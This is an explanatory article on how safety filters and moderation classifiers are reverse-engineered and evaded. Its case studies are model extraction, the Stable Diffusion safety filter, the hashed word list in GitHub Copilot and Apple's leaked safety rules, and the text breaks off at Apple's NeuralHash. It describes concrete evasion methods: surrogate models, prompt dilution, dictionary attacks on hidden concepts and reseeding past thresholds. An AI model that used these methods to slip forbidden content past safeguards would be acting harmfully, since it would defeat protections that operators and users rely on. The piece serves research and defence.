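# Reverse-engineering safety filters and moderation classifiers to evade them

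## Safety filters and the ways to learn how one decides

A safety filter is software that allows or blocks content under a content policy. Social networks filter comments and pictures, and companies that offer chatbots or image generators filter what users type and what the model returns. Some filters only compare the content with a list of forbidden words or known images. Others are moderation classifiers, which are models trained to label content as hateful, sexual, violent and so on. A filter that checks the input or output of a chatbot's language model is usually called a guardrail.

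Operators publish their content policies, but seldom the exact rule that the software applies. Reverse-engineering a filter means working out that rule from the outside, well enough to predict which inputs will pass. Security researchers, abusers and people living under censorship use much the same methods to do this, for different purposes. Researchers want to find out how much a filter can withstand. Abusers want to get forbidden material through. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) names spam, malware and network-anomaly detectors as systems that an adversary would copy to evade them. People living under censorship want to send news or cartoons that a filter would otherwise delete.

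### Where the filter sits

A filter that runs before the model can check only the request, while one that runs after it can check the model's actual output, which is better evidence but is available later. Many operators use both. Microsoft, for example, runs the user's prompt and the model's completion through the same set of classifiers on its cloud platform. Vendors divide the work differently. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an inventory of such controls, Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its own servers and returns a refusal as an explicit signal in the response, Google lets customers of its Vertex platform configure filters for four categories of harm, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supplies only the scaffolding, for which the customer writes the rules. The type of filter also varies. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness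 and safety, distinguishes safeguard language models, programmable guardrails and guardrails built on other kinds of machine learning. An outsider who gets a refusal may therefore not know whether it came from the vendor's filter, the customer's filter or the language model itself.

Some filters, such as the one in the image generator Stable Diffusion, ship with the product and run on the user's device. This gives the operator much less control, because the user has the files and can run the filter as often as they like without anyone else seeing.

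Developers can also use public moderation services, which take text or an image sent to a web address and return an assessment for use in the developer's own application. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for one such service, describes it as free to use. The service is meant for people who want to block content, but others can use it to find out what it would block.

### From an input to a label

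Take the comment "I hate black cats!", which comes from Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, an account of how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. A language model first turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text in such a way that similar texts lie close together. Eight small networks then read the embedding, one for each category or severe subcategory of undesired content, and each returns a score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident the model is that the comment belongs there. The operator compares each score with a threshold, the cut-off for that category. The outcome of the comparison is the label: allow or block. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, $s_k$ the score for category $k$ and $t_k$ its threshold, the filter blocks $x$ whenever

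$$s_k(e(x)) \geq t_k$$

for at least one $k$.

The service's documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film. The service flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so a developer may have chosen the threshold that determines the final decision. Microsoft uses a coarser scale. According to its *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, the classifiers sort content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium, high), and the default setting blocks medium and above.

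A filter that blocks the harmless comment about cats produces a false positive. OpenAI's testers ran into false positives when the model gave high hate scores to sentences containing words that can refer to race, whatever the sentence was about. The team added artificial training examples to correct this. A false negative is a forbidden input that gets through. Markov and colleagues report that their model was weak on typing errors and deliberately altered spellings, so one would expect false negatives there.

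To see how reducing one of the two errors increases the other, suppose 10,000 messages reach a filter and 340 of them violate the policy. That share matches a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, in which 3.4% of the texts fell into at least one undesired category. The error rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Violating, blocked | Violating, allowed (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, allowed |
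|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 306 | 34 | 193 | 9,467 |
| 0.8 | 238 | 102 | 48 | 9,612 |

At the lower threshold, the filter wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless messages, but nearly two in five of the messages it blocks are harmless because harmless messages are much more common than violations. Raising the threshold prevents most of these mistaken blocks but triples the number of violations that get through.

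Tests of a guardrail show the same tension. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports the results of putting a filter in front of a small open language model and sending it 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The model answered 527 of the harmful prompts without the filter and 17 with it, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27. A less strict setup, which let some prompts through and checked the model's answer afterwards, reduced the wrongful refusals to 10, but 40 harmful prompts were answered. An operator who has to keep customers will therefore usually tolerate some false negatives, and an evader needs only to find prompts that the filter misses.

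Evaders can also make their own adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier errs while their meaning to people stays the same. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the filter. It means little without a definition of success, because a filter may pass an altered text only because the alteration removed what was objectionable.

### Reading, copying and searching

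The most direct way to learn how a filter decides is to read it. If the filter is a plain word list, reading the list is enough. Security researchers call access "white-box" when someone has a filter's code and parameters, and "black-box" when they see only its answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data, so someone with a copy of a shipped filter would often count as a "gray-box" attacker. The training data matters less for evasion, because a person with the parameters can compute the score of any input on their own machine. They can also compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest (the opposite direction lowers it fastest).

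If the filter runs on someone else's server, an outsider can train a surrogate, a local model that stands in for the target. In model extraction, the outsider sends inputs to the target, records its decisions and trains the surrogate to reproduce them, mistakes included. The outsider can instead train the surrogate on a public labelled dataset for the same task, such as a research dataset of hateful comments. This requires no queries and leaves no trace at the target, but the surrogate is then trained to match the annotators' judgments of what is hateful, which may differ from what the filter blocks.

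Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of methods for stealing models, set out the measures that keep these cases apart. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the surrogate labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which surrogate and target agree. For a target $f$, a surrogate $\hat f$ and $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big),$$

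where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each agreement and 0 otherwise. If the target wrongly blocks the comment about cats, a faithful surrogate blocks it too and loses accuracy by doing so.

OpenAI's own figures suggest how far a classifier trained on public data can fall short of a working filter. Markov and colleagues tested classifiers on the company's traffic, using a measure on which a perfect score is 1. For hateful content, a model trained only on public data scored 0.417, while one also trained on artificial examples and 60,000 labelled samples from the traffic scored 0.843. These scores measure correctness, not how closely a surrogate matches the filter it copies, but a surrogate builder who has only public data starts with the weaker of the two training sets.

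An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, which is called transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that this happens even between models of quite different design, such as support-vector machines and decision trees. An attacker with white-box access to a surrogate model can therefore make adversarial examples on it and send only the finished ones to the target.

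A searcher can also work without a surrogate by submitting an input to the live filter, looking at the answer, changing something and submitting again. The search depends heavily on what the filter returns. If a change lowers a score from 0.86 to 0.81, the searcher knows that it helped, even though the filter would block both versions. If the filter returns only a label, the searcher sees no difference until the input crosses the threshold. An operator's own engineers use a similar procedure for testing. Markov and colleagues removed pieces of text from training examples, one after another, for as long as the score stayed high, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16 and showed which characters the score depended on.

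This kind of search finds inputs that pass, but it may not show how the filter decides in general. It also uses up the query budget, which is the number of inputs someone can submit before cost, a rate limit or a ban stops them. Free services have query budgets too. OpenAI, for example, applies rate limits to its moderation model. Extraction uses the same budget, but mostly while building the surrogate, which the attacker can then query without limit.

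### Where extraction and substitute training come from

Model extraction grew out of learning theory, which had long studied how many queries an algorithm needs to reproduce an unknown function. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek applied the idea to detectors like those used against spam. They showed how to recover a linear classifier from labels alone by searching for inputs almost exactly on its boundary. Tramèr and colleagues then studied the prediction services of companies such as Amazon and BigML, which returned scores to many decimal places. For logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, the score is $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, where $x$ holds the $d$ features of the input and the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are secret. Inverting this formula turns each score into a linear equation in the same $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are generally enough to solve for the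 entire model. On Amazon's service, the team copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. Withholding the scores did not prevent extraction, but it increased the number of queries needed by a factor of up to 100. The team still copied small neural networks that returned only labels, with more than 98% agreement after an average of 108,200 queries.

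Training a surrogate, or "substitute" in older usage, to evade a target goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017). Earlier attackers had needed either the target's parameters or a large labelled dataset, but this team needed only labels from the target. They began with a small set of inputs, in one experiment 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, and had the target label them. They trained a substitute on those labels, found the directions in which its output changed most, generated new inputs along those directions, had the target label these too, and repeated the cycle. The target was a digit recogniser on the commercial service MetaMind, with an accuracy of about 95%. The substitute built from the trackpad drawings was only 67% accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial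 examples made on it. When the team started with 150 digits from a standard test set instead, the target misclassified 84.24%. Targets on Amazon's and Google's services misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, respectively.

So a rather poor copy was good enough, and in another test, on traffic signs, a less accurate substitute worked as well as more accurate ones. This is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues, who expected extraction to be harder than evasion and found support for this in earlier theory and experiments. Making a filter hard to copy accurately does not by itself make it hard to evade.

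Both teams used their own accounts to train the models they attacked, and both informed the companies. The models classified digits, traffic signs or rows of survey data, and none was a safety filter. Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. A digit can be given any of nine wrong labels, but the only wrong answer for a message that should be blocked is to allow it. Pictures are also convenient to attack because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount that nobody notices. The smallest possible change to a text replaces one character, which a reader can see, and replacing a word may change what the sentence means.

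## The Stable Diffusion safety filter

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, for anyone to download. Comparable generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E ran only on their owners' servers. The software published with Stable Diffusion included a safety filter, which checks each finished image and replaces it with a black one if it is too similar to any of 17 forbidden concepts. Anyone could read the code, but the concepts were hidden because the developers had stored them as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and had not published the corresponding words.

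That autumn, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that they had recovered nearly all of those words. People were using this filter, unlike the digit recognisers in the early extraction experiments, and anyone can check the team's account of it against the public code.

### How the filter decides

The filter relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training pushes the embedding of an image towards the embedding of its caption. The embedding of a dolphin photograph therefore ends up near that of the phrase "a dolphin". This lets a developer build a detector without collecting example pictures. The developer writes a phrase for the thing to be blocked, stores its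 embedding and measures how close the embedding of each new image comes to it. The filter's developers did this for 17 phrases and published only the resulting embeddings.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between an image and a phrase is low even when the phrase fits the image well, so each concept's threshold is around 0.2.

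The company Hugging Face (2023) distributes the filter's code in diffusers, its library for running image generators. The code turns the finished image into an embedding $v$ and compares it with three "special care" vectors $d_1, d_2, d_3$, which have thresholds $u_1, u_2, u_3$ of their own. Exceeding one of these thresholds does not block the image, but it sets an adjustment $a$ that makes the rest of the check stricter:

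$$a=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if } \cos(v,d_j)>u_j \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The code then compares $v$ with the 17 concept vectors $c_i$, whose thresholds are $t_i$, and blocks the image if

$$\cos(v,c_i)-t_i+a>0$$

for at least one $i$. Adding 0.01 to the left-hand side has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01, or about a twentieth of their value. The code also rounds each result to three decimals, so an image that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 still passes.

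Take two harmless pictures of a swimming pool, one showing adults and the other a family with small children. All the numbers are invented.

| | Adults at the pool | Family at the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest special-care vector (threshold 0.200) | 0.170 | 0.215 |
| Adjustment | 0 | 0.010 |
| Similarity to the closest forbidden concept (threshold 0.210) | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Similarity minus threshold plus adjustment | −0.006 | +0.004 |
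| Label | allow | block |

The two pictures are equally close to the forbidden concept, and the second exceeds the threshold only because it contains children. The developers presumably accepted such false positives to make the check on images of children stricter.

The pseudocode in the appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper reverses the adjustment, applying 0.01 to images that match no special-care vector. The version given here matches the paper's main text and the code. According to a comment in the code, operators can raise the starting value of $a$ from 0 if they want a stricter filter and can accept more wrongly blocked images. But when an image matches a special-care vector, the code sets $a$ to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. An operator who had raised the starting value to 0.03 would therefore get a laxer check on the images that should get a stricter one.

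### Recovering the hidden concepts

Hiding a phrase by storing only its embedding is similar to how a website stores a password as a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. Someone who steals the hash can still try to guess the password by hashing every word in a dictionary and looking for a match. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, and it works well against common words but not against long random passwords.

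How hard a secret is to guess depends on its entropy, which measures how many possibilities a guesser has to consider. The phrase behind an embedding is much easier to guess than the embedding's 768 numbers. A word drawn at random from the 10,000 most common in English has only about 13 bits of entropy, less than a password of three random letters. The filter's phrases are easier to guess than random ones, because someone who lists what an image generator should not show will choose short, familiar expressions on a few predictable subjects.

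Rando and colleagues first had to find out which version of CLIP had produced the vectors, since another version would give different numbers for the same word. The filter had no documentation, but they found the version in unmerged changes in the code repository. They then listed common English words, profanities, and the names of body parts and large Reddit forums, computed each entry's embedding and compared it with the stored vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor anyone can rent for less than a dollar.

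CLIP made the guessing easier than a real hash would have. Changing one letter of a password completely changes a good hash, so a close guess gives no more information than a distant one. CLIP places related phrases close together, so each word of a two-word concept may already show a high similarity on its own. The team used this to build longer phrases by hand from the ten closest single words. Without these hints, they would have had to blindly try the 100 million ordered pairs of 10,000 words, which would have taken about a week at the same speed. They were in the same position as someone searching a live filter that returns scores.

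The search recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, the best guesses reached similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. Of the three special-care concepts, which all describe children, the search recovered two exactly and reached 0.94 on the third.

After the paper came out, the team learned of a file that listed the concepts in plain words. It was in a repository of LAION, the organisation whose image collection the developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. No page linked to the file, and the developers had not mentioned it when a user asked them directly about the hidden concepts. The file confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. Two of the three guesses were nearly right. The guess with a similarity of 0.93 described people in general, whereas the phrase on the list described children, which is an important difference. A similarity in that range therefore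 indicates the right subject but not the exact wording. The file also lists five special-care concepts where the filter has three, a difference that Rando and colleagues could not explain.

The attack requires the stored vectors. An outsider who sees only the outputs of a filter running on a server has nothing to compare guesses with. The same reasoning applies to other hidden lists that ship inside products, as long as their entries are short and the outsider can compute the encoding.

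### What the list covered

All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and none covers violence, gore or other disturbing content. This explains why the filter let every violent image through in the team's earlier tests, even when the victim was a child. The special-care vectors don't help block these images, because they only tighten the thresholds for the 17 concepts. The filter also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time.

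Someone who had only tried out the filter could have noticed that violent images passed, but could not have told whether a threshold was too loose or the filter had no concept for violence. An operator needs to know which it is because the fixes differ. An operator can tighten loose thresholds by raising a single number in the code, called the adjustment. If the concept is missing, raising the adjustment will block more nudity and more harmless images, and will catch violent ones only by accident. The operator then needs a second filter, but has no reason to install one without knowing about this gap.

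The filter also blocked images that broke no rules. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, none of them sexually explicit, and the filter blocked 8. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. With only 15 pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, but the difference from the other names is unlikely to be due to chance. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, apparently because of an association in its training data. The team considered this unfair, since people who break no rules can have their pictures blocked far more often than other people's.

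Users ran into stranger cases. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes getting a black square when she asked for an illustration with dolphins. In the Hugging Face discussion *NSFW for chest xrays*, mauricio-repetto reported that the filter flagged many chest X-rays to which he had added a little noise. Rando and colleagues cite abstract pictures that matched both a forbidden concept and a special-care one. These anecdotes don't establish how often such errors occur. But the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of how to keep generated images inoffensive, gives the filter's high false positive rate as the reason for using other detectors.

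The original code gave users little information about a block. Boykis shows that it returned the black image with a message that some unsuitable content might have been detected and a suggestion to try a different prompt or seed. The seed is the random starting point from which the model develops an image, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. The suggestion was sensible for a user whose picture of a dolphin had been blocked, but it was just as useful to someone whose forbidden picture had scored slightly above a threshold, because another seed might produce one that scored slightly below it.

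### Why extra detail weakens the match

Rando and colleagues also found a way past the filter, which they call prompt dilution, that required no knowledge of the hidden concepts. If a prompt asks for many other things besides the forbidden subject, the resulting image may pass even though that subject is plainly visible. In one of their examples, about half of the images passed.

The reason lies in the embedding, which describes the image as a whole. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of a picture with $m$ equally prominent and unrelated subjects is the sum of $m$ vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. If only the first subject has anything to do with the forbidden concept $c$, and has a similarity of $s$ when shown alone, the similarity of the whole picture is

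$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

With an invented $s$ of 0.26 and a threshold of 0.19, the filter blocks the subject shown alone. Adding one unrelated subject of equal weight lowers the similarity to 0.18, and the filter lets the picture through. Real CLIP embeddings do not add up this neatly, but adding unrelated content still lowers the similarity. A human moderator, by contrast, would judge a picture explicit because of one explicit detail, whatever surrounds it. A filter that took the highest value over all parts of an image would come closer to this judgment than one that in effect averages them.

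The team hypothesized that dilution would also defeat the special-care rule. They suggested splitting each image into components and checking each one, or retraining CLIP so that explicit content weighs more in the embedding. They also noted that a check on the prompt, such as the one DALL·E had, makes it harder to evade the filter through wording alone. Later designs follow similar lines. NudeNet, a detector now in common use, looks for exposed body parts in separate regions of an image. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares a prompt with sets of harmful and benign concepts instead of one phrase at a time, and uses the result to locate unsafe regions in the image.

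Dilution also shows that keeping the list secret did little to prevent evasion. An evader only had to be able to try a few prompts, and did not need even a poor copy of the filter.

### The argument over documentation

Rando and colleagues based their criticism on Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if an opponent knows how it works. A safety filter that depends on the secrecy of its components breaks this rule. The team thought developers should document what a filter blocks, so that people who build on it can judge the risks and add what is missing, and outside experts can help improve it. They added that a hidden list invites suspicion, because outsiders cannot tell whether the filter blocks only what it should or also censors other things. They directed this complaint equally at Stability AI's filter and OpenAI's filter for DALL·E.

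Drawing again on computer security, they recommended a public, regularly updated record of each filter's known failures, like the catalogues of software vulnerabilities that security teams use, and a contact to whom outsiders can report new ones. They also favoured releasing models in stages. Stability AI had announced a controlled release to researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release, which left outsiders almost no time to examine it. The team expected removing sexual images from the training data to prevent far more misuse than any filter on the output.

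The developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect. They told the team that they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit language. On Hugging Face, natolambert gave a different reason in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed description of the filter for the model's documentation. According to this text, the developers hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely.

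Rando and colleagues accepted the wish to spare users as a valid point but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. It is also a weak reason for hiding the list altogether, since a short note saying that the filter covers only nudity and sex would have offended nobody and told operators most of what they needed. The other reason, hindering attackers, is weaker still. An attacker could get past the obstacle with a minute of computing, and didn't need the words anyway, because anyone with the files already had the vectors and thresholds and could compute the exact result for any image. Hiding the words left operators able to run the filter but unable to tell what it was for.

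This argument is strongest for a filter that ships with the product. If the vectors and thresholds stay on a server, learning the list of concepts helps an outsider, who no longer has to find the gaps by trial and error. An operator could still publish the categories the filter covers and its measured error rates without revealing the vectors or thresholds.

Publishing the code did not end the confusion either. Two years later, Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *Espresso* that the filter's design was not public, and treated the account by Rando and colleagues as a hypothesis, although reading two functions in a public library would have settled the question.

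### Who depended on the filter

People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers did not need to evade its safety filter, because they could run the model without it. Boykis notes that the filter was part of Hugging Face's library, so the model came without one if downloaded directly. The library soon added a single setting that turned the filter off, starting with version 0.5.1, according to a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for an online machine learning course. The post asks readers to do this only for research and never in a service open to the public, and warns that they might otherwise breach the model's licence.

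The filter therefore mattered mainly to people who offered Stable Diffusion to others. Their customers could not switch it off, and an operator might have assumed from the name "safety checker" that it covered violence. Operators continued to rely on the filter for years. In May 2024, the developer rickstaa (2024) turned it on by default in software that runs image generators for other users. The explainer *safety checker* still describes the filter as part of version 0.32.0 of Hugging Face's library.

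Operators could also run Stable Diffusion without the filter and not realise it. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a user who wanted the filter found that the field for its result came back empty. The cause was the version of the library on their machine. A service that checked only for flagged images would have passed every image on to its customers, and an outsider would not have needed to reverse-engineer the filter to evade it.

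### Attacks on the open filter

Researchers have since used the published vectors to attack the filter. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) targeted image editing, in which a user supplies a picture for the model to change. It optimised small alterations to that picture against the filter's vectors and thresholds so that the explicit result would pass. This required white-box access, though not the words behind the vectors, which is why *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the method from black-box attacks.

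Yang and colleagues also attacked prompt filters by searching for prompts that contain no word from a list of sensitive terms but still produce explicit images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83.37% of these prompts, averaged over three detectors, produced at least one explicit image in four tries. One of the detectors was Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, so an image it caught counted as a success for the attack. The success rate therefore measures how often a prompt got past the word list and produced an explicit image, not how many images would then have got past the safety filter. The prompts have since been used to test other defences, including *DiffGuard* (2024), which checks prompts.

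### Filters that use more than one reference point

Das and colleagues kept the idea of comparing images with phrases in CLIP but changed the rule. They saw the weakness of the original in its single reference point for each concept. An attacker only has to move the image away from the forbidden phrase, and any direction will do. Their filter, Espresso, compares the image with a forbidden concept $c_u$ and an acceptable counterpart $c_a$, for example "violence" and "peaceful", and in its basic form blocks the image if

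$$\cos(v,c_u)>\cos(v,c_a).$$

An attacker now has to move the image towards a particular phrase. Dilution should also be less effective against the rule, because extra detail that lowers both similarities in the same proportion does not change which is larger. Das and colleagues then retrained CLIP on a small number of examples to push the embeddings of forbidden and acceptable prompts further apart. They rejected "clothed" as the counterpart to "nudity" because it made the filter block acceptable images that showed only a little skin.

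Espresso and the classifier from an earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, were both tested on prompts that tend to produce offensive images, and then against five automated attacks. The table gives the share of forbidden images that each filter allowed. For the attacks, it shows only the result of the most successful one against each filter.

| Category | Espresso, no attack | Espresso, best attack | Earlier classifier, no attack | Earlier classifier, best attack |
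|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14% | 40% | 39% | 95% |
| Violence | 20% | 38% | 90% | 91% |
| Disturbing | 53% | 70% | 89% | 100% |
| Hateful | 42% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

Espresso did better in every category, in a hard test where Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a complete copy of the filter. But it missed about half of the disturbing images even without an attack. They attribute this to the category being vague, since it covers many different things that one phrase cannot describe. The lower figure for hateful images under attack is odd, but the attacks may have produced cruder images that were easier to recognise.

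Espresso wrongly blocked between 1% and 8% of harmless images, depending on the category. Das and colleagues measured this on 200 captions from a collection of everyday scenes, which would contain few borderline images, such as a man in a swimsuit. They did not compare Espresso with the original Stable Diffusion filter it was meant to improve on, reasoning that the earlier classifier had already outperformed that filter. The size of Espresso's improvement over the original is therefore known only indirectly.

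*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar comparison to the prompt, before the model generates an image. Liu and colleagues observed that the other words in a sentence blur its embedding, a form of dilution in text, so they trained a small additional network that gives more weight to words related to the concept being checked and less to the rest. The filter blocks the prompt if the result is close enough to any concept on a list. Operators can add or remove concepts without retraining.

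In tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Latent Guard labelled 86.8% correctly when the harmful prompts named a listed concept, 82.8% when they used a synonym, and 82.9% when an optimised string of characters replaced the concept. A plain word list scored 80.5% on named concepts, but 54.9% on synonyms and 58.7% on optimised strings, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary CLIP similarity between prompt and concept, the method in this comparison most similar to the Stable Diffusion rule, scored 62.8%, 55.7% and 50.4% on the same three tests. A language model with seven billion parameters beat Latent Guard on the optimised strings, with 86.7%, but took about 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.001 seconds for Latent Guard.

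These results are less reassuring than Espresso's about a determined attacker, because Liu and colleagues took their adversarial prompts from a method that targets the image generator's text encoder and did not optimise any against Latent Guard itself. The error rate would also be a problem for a commercial service. If the filter made errors at the same rate on harmful and harmless prompts, it would block about one harmless prompt in eight. The filter also still needs a complete list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the 578 concepts, accuracy on a separate set of prompts dropped from 79.4% to 54.8%.

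### What image services use

Commercial services say little about their filters, and outside descriptions do not always agree. In 2024, Liu and colleagues believed that the online image generators Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai relied on lists of forbidden words, while Yang and colleagues described both services' filters as AI moderators that screen prompts. Yang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 83.33% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, using ten queries per attempt and human evaluators to judge the images. According to Liu and colleagues, DALL·E 3 combines word lists, a language model that processes the prompt, and a classifier that checks the finished image. A prompt that passes the first two would still have to produce an image that passes the classifier.

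Shi and colleagues name three types of check on finished images as widely used in 2026: NudeNet, a classifier that labels the whole image as safe or unsafe without using a list of phrases, and a check that compares the image with predefined concepts in CLIP, as the 2022 filter did. On a hosted service, a user may see only whether the image was accepted or rejected. The dictionary attack then has no vectors to work on, and an outsider has to learn about the filter from those decisions.

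## Word lists and image fingerprints shipped inside products

Like the developers of Stable Diffusion, other companies have put safety filters on their customers' machines and tried to hide the contents. GitHub scrambled a list of forbidden words for its programming assistant, Copilot. Apple shipped both a program that computes fingerprints of photos and a set of written safety rules for its language models. Outsiders gained access to all of these, but they learned much more about some of the filters than about others.

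### GitHub Copilot's blocked words

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. According to NYU's *Banned*, a short article about the discovery, the list keeps Copilot from responding to offensive terms or producing them. GitHub had stored each word as a hash, so anyone who opened the list saw only numbers.

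Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, adapted John the Ripper, a password-guessing program used by security testers, to recover the words. His code shows that each hash was only 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion different values. That is enough for the filter to work properly, because if the hash spreads words evenly, a harmless word has about a one in 3.7 million chance of accidentally matching one of the 1,170 entries.

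Hiding the words is not enough, because a dictionary attack like the one on Stable Diffusion's filter works here too. A guesser who tries a dictionary of 100,000 words can expect only 0.03 accidental matches across the whole list, so practically every match is a real entry.

Slang, misspellings and words run together are harder to recover because they may not be in any dictionary, so the guesser has to try every combination of letters. There are about 309 million six-letter strings, far fewer than there are hash values, so a match is probably correct. But there are 3.7 quadrillion eleven-letter strings, or about 850,000 for each hash value. A complete search returns the blocked word along with hundreds of thousands of meaningless strings, and the guesser has to work out which of them a company would want to block.

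The search is quick. Dolan-Gavitt (username moyix) published a second program that tries all strings of eleven letters on a graphics card. A commenter replied that a smarter method, working from both ends of the string towards the middle, took about a minute on an ordinary processor. The short hash therefore protected long, unusual entries to some extent, but only by making the result ambiguous. A longer hash would have removed that ambiguity and made guessing easier.

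Websites also protect passwords with deliberately slow hashes and with salts, but GitHub used neither, and neither suits a word filter. If each hash took a tenth of a second, a guesser could still hash the 100,000 words in less than three hours, while Copilot would pause at every word the programmer typed. A salt is a random value that the site mixes into each password before hashing it, so that a guesser has to start again for every entry. With 1,170 separate salts and the slow hash, the guesser would need about 135 days, but the filter would take almost two minutes to check each typed word because it would have to hash the word 1,170 times. Most of the burden would therefore fall on honest users. Websites avoid this delay because they check each password against only one stored hash, rather than a whole list.

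Besides slurs, the recovered list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users, and that the filter was "really just a list of bad words".

Programmers had noticed similar behavior without decoding anything. In a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions when their code dealt with gender. One worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary database fields. It is unclear whether the same list caused this. Another user suggested altering the word or using a code word, which requires no knowledge of the list. The recovered list was therefore convenient for evaders but not necessary. It was more useful to people who wanted to know which words GitHub blocked, because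 they could not have found all 1,170 by noticing when Copilot stopped making suggestions.

### Apple's written rules

Some newer filters replace the word list with a language model, which applies a policy that the developer has written in ordinary English. Willison (2024) published several of the instructions behind Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's phones and computers. One appears to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. It has the model label a user's request as safe or unsafe and name the categories that an unsafe request violates. The twelve categories include gore, violence, hate, self-harm and weapons.

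An outsider can learn from this text what the filter covers, which Stable Diffusion's developers had kept from their users, but cannot predict from it how an image will be labeled. For example, whether a painting of a battle counts as violence depends on how the model applies that word, which the instruction does not show. Someone who also has the model can run it with the instruction to find out, while anyone else still has to guess or test.

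In 2025, a developer reportedly decrypted a larger set of safety rules that Apple ships with its models and posted them on GitHub. The evidence for what they contain is thin. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter called trebligdivad described one file with many rules about avoiding death, alongside others for capitalizing Apple's product names correctly. If that is accurate, Apple used the same mechanism for safety and house style, and counting every rule as censorship would overstate how much Apple blocks. Another commenter pointed out that a common euphemism for killing seemed to be missing. A third replied that people invent new words faster than any list can be updated.

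Reading the files would have revealed that gap without querying Apple's software, but a teenager who uses the euphemism every day would have found it just as quickly.

### How NeuralHash makes a fingerprint

The best-documented case is a system that Apple announced in August 2021 to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that users upload to its iCloud storage service. The system was meant to recognise copies of images that child-safety organisations already knew, not to judge new ones.

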